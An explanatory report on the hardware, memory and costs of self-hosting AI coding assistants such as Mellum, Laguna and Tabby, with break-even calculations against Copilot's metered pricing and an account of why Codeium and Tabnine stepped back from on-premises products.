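Processing a request typically took 400 of JetBrains' 500 milliseconds, leaving about 100 for everything else. At peak times it took more than the full 500. A server in the company's own building shortens the network trip, probably by tens of milliseconds, but cannot make up for a slow or overloaded GPU. A better model can help more. When GitHub introduced a new completion model in 2025, it reported 35% lower latency and three times as many tokens per second.

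### How much memory the weights need

The weights have to fit in the GPUs' memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8.

Laguna S 2.1 is an open-weight model for coding agents from the company Poolside. Poolside's *Laguna S 2.1* gives its size as 118 billion parameters, of which about 8 billion are active for each token. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 118 billion × 16 ÷ 8 bytes, or 236 GB. At 4 bits, they would take up 59 GB. *Laguna S 2.1*, a setup guide from the widely used open-source inference server vLLM, shows that the actual file sizes differ somewhat.

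| Bits per parameter | By the formula | Actual size | GPUs that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 236 GB | 235 GB | Two or more NVIDIA H200s or B200s |
| 8 | 118 GB | 121 GB | Two H200s or one B300 |
| 4 | 59 GB | 72 GB | One H200 or B200, depending on the 4-bit format |

The 4-bit files are larger than the formula suggests because they also store scaling factors and because developers usually keep some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. A buyer who relied on the formula alone might choose a 64 GB GPU and find that the model did not fit.

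A server running Laguna has to keep all 118 billion of the model's parameters in memory, even though each token uses only 8 billion. Laguna is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its layers contain separate blocks of weights called experts. Each of these layers has 256 experts, plus one that every token uses. A small part of the model called the router picks 10 of the 256 for each token. This makes Laguna much faster than an ordinary model of the same size, but the next token, or another user's token in the same batch, may need different experts. If the router picked at random, a batch of 64 tokens would use about 92% of the experts in each of these layers. Real routers spread tokens less evenly, but the server still cannot predict which experts it can leave out, and fetching experts from slower memory for each token would delay every answer.

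### How much memory the users need

The key-value cache comes on top of the weights, and it grows with use. In each layer, the model stores two lists of numbers for every token it has read. The "key" helps later tokens judge whether this one is relevant, and the "value" holds the information they take from it. The size of the cache in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens × simultaneous requests

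The 2 stands for the key and the value. Key-value heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. Doubling either the context length or the number of simultaneous requests doubles the cache.

Laguna has 48 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and its quantised versions store each number in the cache in one byte. Only 12 of the layers keep the whole text in the cache. The other 36 are sliding-window layers, which use only the last 512 tokens and can discard anything older. Each additional token therefore takes up 2 × 12 × 8 × 128 bytes, or about 25 KB, compared with about 98 KB if all 48 layers kept the whole text. The sliding windows add a fixed 38 MB per request.

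| Tokens per request | One request | 20 requests | 20 requests if all layers kept the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.24 GB | 4.8 GB | 16 GB |
| 68,000 | 1.7 GB | 34 GB | 134 GB |
| 262,144 | 6.5 GB | 130 GB | 515 GB |

Poolside's *Laguna M.1*, a model with 225 billion parameters, has no sliding windows, so all 70 of its layers cache the whole text. At the same one byte per cached value, a 68,000-token request would take up 9.7 GB, nearly six times as much as with Laguna S 2.1.

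A small model can still need a large cache. The published Mellum has 30 layers, each with 24 key-value heads of dimension 128. At two bytes per number, each token takes up about 369 KB of cache, roughly 15 times as much as in Laguna. A full prompt of 8,192 tokens needs 3 GB, more than a third the size of the model's weights. That probably explains why JetBrains wanted GPUs with at least 80 GB of memory for an 8 GB model.

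### Tabby

Tabby, which is unrelated to Tabnine, is an open-source coding assistant that companies can run themselves. According to its README, it needs no separate database or cloud service and can run on consumer GPUs. Other company software can connect to it through a documented interface. In early 2025, its developers added support for LDAP, a common system for company logins.

*TabbyML Code Completion*, a guide from a GPU-rental marketplace, describes a typical installation. An administrator starts the server as a container and picks a model. The choices range from a StarCoder model with 1 billion parameters, which fits on a GPU with 4 GB of memory, to one with 15 billion. Developers install a plug-in for VS Code, JetBrains' editors or Vim. The server searches the company's repositories for relevant code and has a dashboard for viewing usage and managing accounts.

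According to the website AgentBrisk, an air-gapped server can run without outgoing connections once staff have brought in the weights by an approved transfer. They also need to bring in the container and the editor plug-ins. Tabby suits a team that wants to choose its own model and can maintain its own server.

### JetBrains AI Enterprise

JetBrains sells a more managed version of the same idea. Its AI Enterprise product runs on IDE Services, a server for managing a company's JetBrains editors. The editors send completion requests to this server, which forwards them to Mellum in a separate container. For chat, JetBrains' *AI Enterprise in isolated infrastructure* (2026) recommends adding a local model server with an OpenAI-compatible interface. It mentions Claude and GPT as models that such servers can offer, but a customer on an air-gapped network can use only models whose weights it has.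 This excludes Claude and all OpenAI models except the open-weight ones.

The management server needs little hardware. JetBrains' *System requirements* asks for two processor cores and 3 GB of memory, with at least two copies running in case one fails. Mellum needs a data-centre GPU. In its March 2026 documentation, JetBrains gave these targets for a single machine:

| GPU | Requests per second | Seats | Half of answers within | 90% of answers within |
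|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 1 | Testing only | 500 ms | 1,500 ms |
| L40 | 5 | Under 750 | 250 ms | 1,000 ms |
| H100 | 10 | 750–1,500 | 250 ms | 750 ms |
| H200 | 11 | 750–1,750 | 250 ms | 750 ms |

These are targets, and a customer should test them with its own code. In December 2025, JetBrains expected only one request per second from the L40.

To install Mellum, the customer gets an access token from JetBrains' sales team, creates a key pair to establish trust between the two servers, and enters the version of Mellum it wants in a configuration file. An ordinary installation then connects to JetBrains over the internet to verify its licence, check for updates, and download editors and plug-ins. An air-gapped customer needs another way to do each of these. For the management server, JetBrains describes a manual transfer much like Codeium's, in which the container is saved as a file. Updates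 are transferred the same way.

JetBrains has also published Mellum's weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so a company can run the model without buying AI Enterprise. JetBrains (2025) offers the model in a ready-made container for NVIDIA hardware. Without AI Enterprise, a company running Mellum would have to supply its own gateway, context search and filtering.

### Completion and agents on the same hardware

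The same GPU can support far more completion users than agent users. JetBrains expects Mellum to serve up to 1,750 seats on one H200. At 11 requests per second, each taking about a quarter of a second, the server would handle only about three at a time. Even with full prompts, the caches for those three requests would take up about 9 GB, so speed limits the service long before memory does.

Agents put a very different load on the server. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 761 million model calls by Copilot's agent in one week of June 2026. A typical call had a prompt of 68,000 tokens and an output of 247, not counting the model's reasoning. The median session had 15 calls, and the agent started 87% of calls, after reading a file or running a command.

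Loading the 4-bit weights of Laguna S 2.1 on the same H200 leaves at most 69 GB of its 141 GB of memory free. That is enough for about 40 agent sessions of 68,000 tokens each, or 10 at the quantised model's maximum of 262,144. Forty active sessions might serve several times as many employees, since few people use an agent all the time. But memory sets only an upper limit on the number of sessions, and 40 agents working at once might be too slow to be useful.

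Prefix caching matters much more for agents. Counting only the active weights, Laguna needs about 18 times as much computation to read 68,000 tokens from scratch as Mellum needs to read a full prompt. But each agent call mostly repeats the one before, and Liu and colleagues found that on average 90% of the prompt was cached while the agent worked on a single request. With 90% cached, Laguna needs less than twice as much computation as Mellum. The cached share fell to 55% when the developer sent a new message and to 8% after a switch to another model.

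The server must also either keep or discard each session's 1.7 GB cache while a developer reads the agent's work, which often takes several minutes. Discarding the cache frees memory for other sessions but slows the next answer. A company that runs both completion and agent models should probably give completion its own GPU, because reading one long agent prompt could use up the half-second available for a completion.

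### Running a model on a developer's own machine

Some developers can do without a server. Mellum is too slow for completion on an ordinary processor, but JetBrains' editors include completion models about 40 times smaller that run on the developer's computer and never send code anywhere. Pavlichenko and colleagues compared the two in live use by measuring the share of code that developers wrote with completion, including the editor's traditional suggestions. The share was 25% for Python and 42% for Java with the local models, and 39% and 49% with a cloud version of Mellum. The small models are clearly useful, especially for Java.

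A company can also combine a small model on the developer's machine with a large one on a server. Lu and colleagues trained a 121-million-parameter model that completed 37.8% of lines correctly and ran twice as fast on a developer's machine as a 7-billion-parameter model on a server. Their system tries the small model first and calls a large one if the small model's confidence is low or the developer ignores its suggestion. In tests, this reduced calls to the large model by 46% and response time by about 26% on average. It was also 8.9% more accurate than always using the large model, because the small model's failed suggestions helped the system search for context. The large model can run on the company's own server, so this design also works for self-hosting.

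Agent models need much more memory. Poolside designed *Laguna XS.2* for local machines. It has 33 billion parameters, which would take up about 17 GB at 4 bits by the formula. Laguna S 2.1 needs at least 71 GB of system memory, according to its listing, *Laguna S 2.1*, in LM Studio, a program that runs models on personal computers. Laguna S 2.1 also runs on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI work. A developer with such a machine can run an agent privately, but buying one for every developer leaves much of the hardware idle.

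### Where these services break

Developers tend to work at the same hours, so requests peak well above the average. Copilot's 400 million requests a day average about 4,600 per second, and its peak was about 8,000 per second, or 1.7 times the average. Copilot's users are spread around the world, so a company in one time zone will probably have sharper peaks. In Liu and colleagues' US-only data, daytime activity reached four to five times the baseline level.

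JetBrains' figures leave limited room for this. Its December 2025 documentation estimated an average of 2 requests per second for 500 seats, or 7 for 1,750 seats at the same rate. The H200's limit of 11 is only about 1.6 times that. If JetBrains' average includes nights and weekends, a busy morning could easily exceed the limit. Requests would then queue, and the GPU would generate completions that developers no longer wanted. A company that hosts its own model needs spare GPUs for its busiest hour, whereas a hosted vendor can share them among customers.

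**Stale models.** A self-hosted model stays the same until the customer updates it, whereas a vendor can replace a hosted model overnight. As libraries change, the self-hosted model may suggest outdated functions. Even a customer that installs every update depends on how often the vendor improves the self-hosted version. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the Mellum version in JetBrains' sample configuration changed only from 2025.4.23 to 2025.4.24. *Introducing Mellum2* describes an open-weight successor, released by JetBrains in June 2026, that handles a wider range of tasks. It has 12 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active, and fits on a single data-centre GPU, according to vLLM's *Mellum2 12B A2.5B Instruct*. A customer that wants to switch still has to test and install it.

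A model that has never seen a company's internal libraries can only guess their function names unless the service's context search finds them. Searches that count shared tokens are fast, but they can miss a relevant function that uses different words. Lu and colleagues give an example in which a small model wrote almost the right line but put `obs_pool` where the code needed `obs`. A large model, given context from an ordinary search, was further off. When the researchers searched the repository again using the small model's line, they found the exact line in another file, and the large model then got it right. Administrators can easily miss this failure because the server still responds quickly and without errors. They can catch it by removing known lines from the company's code and checking whether the service restores them.

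## What it costs to run the model yourself

A GPU costs the same each hour whether or not anyone uses it, while a hosted vendor charges by the developer or by the token. A company considering its own server therefore needs to know how much work the server will do and what a vendor would charge for the same work.

### Cost per token

The basic formula is:

cost per million tokens = hourly machine cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second at full load × utilisation)

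Utilisation is the number of tokens a server produces as a share of the number it could produce. Suppose a server costs $10 an hour and can produce 2,500 tokens a second, or 9 million an hour. At full utilisation, a million tokens cost $1.11. At 10% utilisation, the server produces only 900,000 tokens for the same $10, so a million tokens cost $11.11.

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured this effect by sending requests at different rates to an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100, which cost $6.98 an hour.

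| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Multiple of full-load cost | 99% of answers begin within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 24.4 | 54 ms |
| 10 | $0.79 | 2.5 | 85 ms |
| 25 | $0.37 | 1.2 | 259 ms |
| 50 | $0.32 | 1.0 | 995 ms |
| 100 | $0.31 | 1.0 | 5,011 ms |

At the cheapest request rates, developers would wait a second or more for the first token, which is too long for code completion. At 25 requests a second, the server is fast enough and costs only 18% more than at full load. But JetBrains' estimate of 2 requests a second for 500 seats implies that a company with 250 developers averages one request a second, the most expensive rate in the table. Patil's requests had 512 tokens of input and 256 of output, whereas a completion has a long prompt and a short answer, so the dollar amounts don't carry over, though the steep fall in cost as the request rate rises probably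 does.

In Patil's data, a single model cost between 17.5 and 36.3 times as much per token at one request per second as at full load. The headline range of $0.21 to $15.25 per million tokens overstates the effect of load because the two ends come from different models, and the more expensive one used two GPUs.

### Why a company's own server sits idle

A team in one time zone works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a server kept completely busy during working hours would have a utilisation of 24%. Actual utilisation is lower because the company has to buy enough capacity for the busiest hour. If the average working hour is half as busy as the peak, utilisation falls to 12%, and the $10 server's tokens cost about $9.30 per million.

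A hosted vendor uses much more of the capacity of the same hardware. Copilot's average load, for example, was about 58% of its peak. At that utilisation, a million tokens from the $10 server would cost $1.93. A company with large teams in California, Poland and India gets some of the same benefit if its rules let those teams share a server.

A company that rents GPUs by the hour can switch them off at night, which in this example raises utilisation of the paid hours to 50%. A company that owns its GPUs can't reduce its paid hours this way, but it can use the GPUs at night for work that nobody is waiting for, such as automated code review or long agent tasks.

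### What the hosted alternative costs

Until June 2026, Copilot's price depended little on how much computing a developer used. Each plan included a number of premium requests, and a short question could cost the customer as much as an agent session lasting hours. GitHub absorbed much of the difference, which it called unsustainable (GitHub, 2026). On 1 June it replaced the requests with AI Credits, which developers spend on input, output and cached tokens at each model's published API rates. Seat prices stayed at $19 a month for Business and $39 for Enterprise, and every plan still includes code completions.

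At first the seats came with extra credits. According to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026), the monthly allowance then fell from $30 to $19 for Business and from $70 to $39 for Enterprise. A developer already using more than $70 of credits a month on an Enterprise seat therefore cost $31 more a month for the same work. Cross (2026) reported in *GitHub Copilot Gains Autonomous Agent Capabilities* that, from 28 October, GitHub moved enterprise access to all of Copilot's agent features onto a single credit system, at one cent per credit. An Enterprise seat's $39 allowance is 3,900 credits.

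Because the allowance now equals the seat price, the average bill per developer is the seat price or the metered usage, whichever is greater. A developer who uses only completion costs $19 on the Business plan, and one who uses $400 of agent work costs $400. *GitHub Copilot Moves to Usage-Based Billing in 2026* (Chen, 2026) reported total costs of $200 to $600 per developer a month for teams that use both completion and agents. That is a trade-press figure, and a company that already uses a hosted agent is better off using its own bill in the calculation.

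### Break-even for completion

The number of developers at which self-hosting starts to save money is:

break-even number = fixed monthly cost ÷ (hosted price per developer − running cost per developer)

The fixed cost covers machines and staff. The running cost covers expenses that grow with the number of developers, such as a licence fee for the harness.

A company that wants only code completion might rent two H100s, one of them as a spare. At Patil's price of $6.98 an hour per GPU, close to the $6.88 that *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) gives for two other cloud providers, they cost $10,191 for a month of 730 hours. A quarter of the time of an engineer who costs the company $16,000 a month adds $4,000, for a total of $14,191. With a free harness such as Tabby, each additional developer adds almost nothing to that. Copilot Business costs $19 per developer per month, so the company breaks even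 at about 747 developers. By JetBrains' targets, one H100 should be able to serve that many.

| Change to the example | Break-even number of developers |
|---|---|
| None | 747 |
| No spare GPU | 479 |
| Half an engineer instead of a quarter | 958 |
| Harness licence at $10 per developer | 1,577 |
| Owned GPUs instead of rented ones | 356 |

The ownership figure uses the assumptions in *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026): an eight-GPU server for $285,000, 18% more for networking and storage, five-year financing at 9.33%, and upkeep and data-centre space. These costs total about $119,000 a year, or $1.70 per GPU-hour, and electricity adds at most $0.19 per GPU-hour. The company would need a use for the other six GPUs, or it would be paying for them to sit idle.

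The computing itself is cheap. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) estimates that a busy A100 rented at $2.50 an hour can run an 8-billion-parameter model for about $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.23 per million output tokens. At JetBrains' average rate, a developer makes roughly 2,300 completion requests in a 160-hour month, which would cost about a dollar even with full prompts of 8,192 tokens and suggestions of 50 tokens. Nearly all of the cost in the example therefore goes to idle GPUs and staff.

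The example also makes self-hosting look better than it is, because it counts the whole $19 as the price of completion, although the seat includes $19 of credits for other features. If the company would use those credits anyway, giving up the seat saves nothing, and self-hosting for completion alone never breaks even. A company whose clients forbid outside servers has to self-host, and in the example privacy costs it about $28 per developer a month with 300 developers.

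### Break-even for agents

Self-hosting agents takes more hardware than self-hosting code completion, but it replaces a much larger bill. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, on four NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They priced each GPU at $4 an hour, near the bottom of the market range of $3.70 to $5.90, which comes to $11,680 a month for all four. Half of an engineer's time, at the earlier salary, adds $8,000 a month. The smaller option in the table uses two B200s, each running a copy of Poolside's Laguna S 2.1, and the same amount of engineering time.

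| Hosted price per developer | GLM-5.2 on four B200s | Laguna S 2.1 on two B200s |
|---|---|---|
| $39 (flat Enterprise seat) | 505 | 355 |
| $200 | 99 | 70 |
| $400 | 50 | 35 |
| $600 | 33 | 24 |

The first row differs from the others because of metering. When a vendor charged $39 per developer however long the agent ran, a company would have needed over 500 developers for the saved fees to cover a server, and that server could not have served them all. When metered use comes to $400 per developer, the company needs only 50 developers to cover it.

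The formula works only if the machines can serve the number of developers it gives, which is uncertain for agents. If four B200s could serve only 25 developers, the GPUs alone would cost $467 per developer, more than the $400 hosted price, and adding developers wouldn't help because each group of 25 would need another four GPUs. A company should test how many of its own developers a machine can serve before it calculates a break-even number. It should also consider which hosted model it is replacing, because self-hosting wouldn't save $400 on a developer who could do the same work with a cheaper hosted model.

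Metered prices also make hosted costs easier to cut. A company that sends simple tasks to a cheaper hosted model lowers its bill the same month, while doing this on its own server just leaves the server idle more of the time.

### What published comparisons assume

Published estimates of how long owned hardware takes to pay for itself range from about nine days to decades. They differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how busy the machine is, whether staff costs are included, what share of the tokens are output, and which hosted model the buyer would otherwise use.

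Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues found break-even times of 0.3 to 69.3 months in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025). The shortest was for a $2,000 consumer GPU replacing Claude 4 Opus, and the longest was for sixteen A100s replacing GPT-5. They counted only the cost of GPUs and electricity, and assumed the hardware ran at full capacity for 160 hours a month.

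In one of their middle cases, four A100s running Qwen3-235B cost $60,000. By their formula, the hardware uses $38 of electricity a month to produce tokens that would cost about $1,795 from OpenAI, so it would take 34 months to pay for itself against GPT-5. At half the load, it would take about 70 months. At full load, if the company spends a tenth of the $16,000-a-month engineer's time on the machine, the monthly saving falls to about $157, and the hardware takes more than 30 years to pay for itself.

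Pan and colleagues also counted two output tokens for every input token. Coding agents use far more input than output, with 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens in the typical Copilot call described earlier. GPT-5's output cost eight times as much as its input, so the hosted bill for coding would be far lower per token than in their model. But GPUs also process input faster than they generate output, so self-hosting would cost less per token too, and the comparison would shift toward hosted models by less than the prices alone suggest.

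Higher volume also shortens the payback period for cheap hardware. According to *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), an RTX 5090 card takes 8,772 days (24 years) to pay for itself at 1 million tokens a day. At 30 million, it would take about 292 days. The paper's headline cost of $0.001 to $0.005 per million tokens covers only electricity. The card adds $0.01 to $0.05 per million tokens when its price is spread over two years. Prompts of 8,000 tokens, about the length of a full completion prompt, raise the cost to $0.03.

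*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) compares a rented A100 at $2,241 a month with a hosted price of $0.60 per million tokens. The GPU would have to process 3.7 billion tokens a month to break even, but at 70% utilisation it managed only 288 million, or $7.78 per million tokens. The paper concludes that self-hosting would need more than one GPU to pay off on price, but under its own assumptions each extra GPU adds the same cost and the same output, so the cost per token would not change. Lowering it would require more tokens from each GPU, through a smaller model, larger batches or better software.

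*Agent-as-a-Router* reports a cost of $0.054 per million tokens for a small model on one H100, but its benchmark sent the GPU batches of 64 requests one after another, and a company's developers won't send requests that steadily. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) tested a server with eight B300s and found that owned hardware cost between 1/26 and 1/2 of the cloud price. Mixture-of-experts models saved the most because they produce more tokens per GPU-hour. At a tenth of the tested load, however, each token would cost ten times as much, which is between about 0.4 and 5 times the cloud price.

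Peng and colleagues' study is the most useful for coding because it measured real agent work by one developer. Peng, who works at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron, used Claude Code with Claude Opus for 28 days and then the open-source agent Opencode with GLM for another 28, on the same production code. The Claude period used 15.3 billion tokens and cost $8,785. It would have cost $77,059 without the discount for cached text, which made up 99.3% of the input. A buyer who ignores this discount could therefore overestimate the hosted bill almost ninefold.

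| Cost over 28 days | Claude API | GLM, shared GPUs | GLM, reserved GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or GPUs | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Power, support staff and space | – | $893 | $893 |
| Developer's time on repairs | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |

Self-hosting saved 40% or cost 44% more, depending on how many hours of GPU time were charged to the developer. The shared figure covers 160 hours, a normal working month, and the reserved figure covers all 672 hours in the period. The agents ran around the clock, so counting only 160 hours probably makes self-hosting look cheaper than it was. The paper calculates that the saving disappears above about 405 hours, or if Anthropic gives a discount of about 45%. Labour is priced at Taiwanese rates of $35 an hour for the developer and $3,125 a month for a support engineer shared by about 100 developers. The repairs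 row allows 15 minutes for each of the weaker model's mistakes.

The comparison also changes both the model and where it runs. Hosted services offered GLM at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 906 million tokens of the GLM period would have cost about $1,283 even without a discount for cached text, which is half the cost of the shared GPUs. The saving therefore came from using a cheaper model and far fewer tokens, rather than from running the model in-house.

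Patil's comparison has a smaller problem of the same kind. Running Mixtral, a much weaker model than Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two GPUs at one request a second cost $15.25 per million output tokens, slightly more than Sonnet's output price of $15. But Sonnet customers also pay for input. Patil puts typical input prices at about a fifth of output prices, and each request had two input tokens for every output token, so the hosted total would be around $21 per million output tokens. Self-hosting was cheaper in that case, but the saving would hardly be enough to pay for an engineer.

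### Does completion need a full rack?

In its 2025 notice about Windsurf's self-hosted product, Cognition said that even its best completion model needed a full rack of GPUs. An NVIDIA NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and, at $4 per GPU-hour, costs about $210,000 a month. At $19 per seat per month, it would take 11,066 developers to cover the hardware alone, which is more than all but a few companies have.

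The models of 2026 need much less hardware. GLM-5.2's weights take up about 465 GB at 4 bits and fit on four B200s, which is one of the 18 trays in an NVL72 rack. GLM-5.2 is a large agent model, far bigger than completion requires. JetBrains serves up to 1,500 completion seats from one H100. Laguna S 2.1 fits on a desktop machine, although such a machine may not be able to serve a whole office.

Cognition's claim may have been true of its own model. Serving completions to thousands of developers between keystrokes can take many more GPUs than holding one copy of the weights, and Windsurf's model may have been unusually demanding. But as a general statement about code completion, the claim is wrong by a wide margin. A single B200 at the same price costs $2,920 a month, which 154 seats would cover.

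### Costs that are easy to leave out

**Spare capacity.** A second GPU kept only as a backup halves utilisation. If it shares the normal workload instead, the service slows down when one GPU fails. Companies should also budget for the electricity that idle machines use, which *Who Pays for Thinking?* puts at 10–15% of a GPU's rated power.

**Evaluation and upgrades.** The vendor of a hosted model tests a new model before releasing it, although a careful customer will test it again. A company that hosts its own model has to compare candidates on its own code, check the licence, adjust the prompts and keep the old model running until it has confirmed that the new one works well. If this takes an engineer two weeks, four times a year, it costs nearly $2,500 a month at the salary assumed above, which alone would raise the break-even number for completion from 747 to 877. The company may also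 need GPUs for both models during the change.

The price of hosted models can fall after a company has bought its hardware. Claude 4 Opus cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens in Pan and colleagues' 2025 study. Opus 4.8, a better model, cost $5 and $25 in Peng and colleagues' 2026 study. At the newer prices, one break-even time from the 2025 study, for replacing Claude with a model run on sixteen A100s, rises from 8.7 months to about 26.

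A $120,000 server that saves $5,000 a month pays for itself in two years. If the monthly saving starts at $5,000 but shrinks by 3% a month as hosted prices fall, the server takes three and a half years to pay for itself. If the saving shrinks by 5% a month, the server never pays for itself, because total savings never exceed $100,000. Renting GPUs avoids most of this risk but costs more per hour.

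Cheaper tokens don't always lower hosted bills, because agents use more of them. And an old server can produce better results when someone releases a better model that fits on it. Poolside (2026) reported that Laguna S 2.1 scored 59.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, compared with 49.2% for Laguna M.1, which came out three months earlier and has about twice as many parameters.

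## Why vendors offer, withdraw or restrict on-premises deployment

A vendor with a self-hosted product can sell to companies that would never send it their code. In return, it has to support software on machines it cannot see, and it may have to hand over its weights. Its yearly gain or loss is roughly:

gain = profit from new customers − support and porting − hosted profit displaced − expected loss from leaked weights

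New customers are those who would buy nothing if the vendor sold only a hosted service. Porting means making the product run on each customer's hardware. The displaced profit comes from customers who would have accepted the hosted service but self-host when they can. The expected loss from a leak is the chance that someone copies the weights multiplied by what that would cost the vendor, and both numbers are hard to estimate.

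### The sum with numbers

An example with invented figures shows which terms matter when a vendor decides whether to offer self-hosting. Suppose the vendor can sell self-hosted licences for 15,000 developers, at a profit of $20 per developer a month before support costs. Of these developers, 10,000 work for companies that refuse to use a hosted service. The other 5,000 work for companies that would have accepted one, which would have earned the vendor $25 per developer a month. Eight engineers, at $16,000 a month each, port and support the self-hosted version.

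| Case | New profit | Support and porting | Hosted profit displaced | Left before leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $2.40m | $1.54m | $0.30m | $0.56m |
| Half of the 10,000 come to accept hosting | $1.20m | $1.54m | $0.60m | −$0.94m |
| Hosted profit rises from $25 to $60 | $2.40m | $1.54m | $2.40m | −$1.54m |
| Harness only: $15 profit, four engineers | $1.80m | $0.77m | $0.60m | $0.43m |

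In the original case, if a leak would cost the vendor $50 million, a 1.1% chance of one each year would wipe out the gain. Even without a leak, the vendor loses money if half of the reluctant companies change their minds about hosting, or if the hosted product becomes much more profitable. The vendor would earn a hosted profit of $60 a month if it kept 30% of $200 in monthly metered agent work. That $200 is the bottom of the range Chen reported for teams using both completion and agents.

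In this example, selling only the harness brings in less per developer, but the vendor doesn't have to port a model or risk leaking its weights. This option becomes the better choice once the yearly chance of a $50 million leak exceeds about 0.26%.

A vendor can also try to sell the self-hosted version only to companies that have no alternative, for example by setting a high minimum price or leaving out popular features. If only the 10,000 developers at those companies used it, the vendor would make $864,000 from it before accounting for leaks, regardless of how profitable its hosted service was.

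### What the vendor gives up

A self-hosted installation may send the vendor no usage data, a loss that is harder to put in dollars. When the vendor hosts the product, it can see which suggestions developers accept, how long answers take and where agents get stuck. It can use this information to improve the product even if it has promised not to train on customers' code.

The vendor also loses the ability to charge by the token, unless it trusts the customer's count or builds a meter into the product. This matters less for completion, because a customer who runs the model pays for the computing, so heavy use costs the vendor nothing extra. For agents, however, charging by use can bring in many times the price of a seat.

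Updates also reach self-hosted customers more slowly. On 7 October 2026, GitHub automatically switched existing customers of its AI-detected password alerts to a new model. According to GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026), customers of GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies install on their own machines, will get the same alerts in release 3.23, which they will have to install.

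Self-hosted customers also run many versions on many kinds of machine. GitHub's *Enterprise Server 3.22 release notes* (2026), published with a test version in July, list 18 known problems. Several affect only some installations, such as clusters or servers hosted on Azure, and one upgrade step deletes custom firewall rules. When a hosted service has a bug, the vendor's engineers can inspect the affected machine and fix the bug for all customers at once.

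### Codeium stops taking self-hosted customers

Codeium began as a GPU infrastructure company, so it knew how to install models on other people's hardware. In 2023 it was also a tiny start-up with essentially no security certifications. Large companies would have hesitated to send it their code even where no rule prevented them, and self-hosting meant they did not have to. Codeium also had no hosted product yet, so self-hosting could not take sales away from one.

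Two years later the company, by then called Windsurf, put the self-hosted product into maintenance mode. It gave four reasons in the notice that Cognition now publishes, and each affects a cost or benefit the vendor weighs when deciding whether to offer self-hosting.

| Codeium's reason | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|
| It could now offer hybrid deployment, a German cluster and a service with FedRAMP High authorisation | Fewer customers who would buy only a self-hosted product |
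| Its models had outgrown most customers' hardware | Customers have less to spend on the licence after paying for GPUs |
| Its agents could not run entirely on customers' machines | Higher porting costs, and a more valuable hosted product |
| Companies had become more comfortable with zero data retention | Fewer customers who would buy only a self-hosted product |

Codeium also admitted that its self-hosted product had fallen behind. Developers who tried newer tools at home noticed that the smaller, older models at work were worse. To keep up, self-hosted customers practically had to connect to another company's model, which defeated much of the purpose of self-hosting.

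The notice was partly a sales pitch. On the same day, Codeium introduced a single-tenant hosted service with a minimum commitment, and it offered self-hosted customers financial incentives to switch. It predicted that self-hosting would eventually be the wrong choice for over 99% of developers, but published no data for the figure. Still, the explanation is believable, because the company was giving up a product it described as highly successful.

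Codeium's four published reasons do not include the risk of leaked weights. This is weak evidence that Codeium was not worried about leaks, since a vendor has little to gain by raising the subject with customers who still hold its weights. But Codeium let those customers keep the product until their contracts ended, and it had shipped its weights for two years when it had few other assets. By 2025 the best models in a self-hosted installation belonged to other companies and ran on those companies' servers, so theft from a customer would have exposed only Codeium's smaller models. The four reasons are enough to explain the decision without a fear of theft.

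Two of these reasons have since weakened. Open-weight agent models now run on a few GPUs, and GitLab and IBM both sell agents that work with a model on the customer's machines. Codeium did not rule out returning to self-hosted deployment if the technology changed. But better open-weight models would not bring back customers who had become comfortable with a hosted service, and they would give any remaining self-hosted customers less reason to pay for Codeium's own model.

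### Tabnine and the limits of a privacy market

Tabnine made private deployment central to its identity. When its chief technology officer, Eran Yahav, appeared on SE Radio's *Eran Yahav on the Tabnine AI Coding Assistant* (2025), protecting developers' privacy was still one of the main topics. Self-hosting lets a company like this win customers whom a larger competitor with a hosted product cannot reach.

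Those customers do not seem to have made Tabnine a large business. In 2025 it laid off 15 of its 80 employees while moving resources to products for large companies. Tricentis bought it in July 2026. Neither company disclosed the price, but CTech estimated it at tens of millions of dollars. If the estimate is right, the price was of roughly the same order as the $55 million Tabnine had raised from investors, a poor result for one of the first companies in a market that grew enormously.

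Tabnine's case suggests that privacy alone was not enough to support a vendor once its rivals had better models and acceptable contracts. Self-hosting does not fully explain Tabnine's poor results, however, because the company also sold a hosted version and was competing with Microsoft and with newer companies that had far more money. A small vendor with an ordinary cloud product might have done no better.

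Tricentis wanted Tabnine's Enterprise Context Engine rather than a model. The engine, which is the focus of Tricentis's announcement, reads a company's code, documents, support tickets and infrastructure descriptions and maps how the parts depend on each other. An agent can use the map to work out what a change might break. Tricentis (2026) plans to use the engine in its own testing agents and advertises that it can run on-premises or fully air-gapped. Tricentis's chief executive, Kevin Thompson, said that quality engineering had never been a "model problem". The engine is part of the harness, and its value depends on access to each customer's systems.

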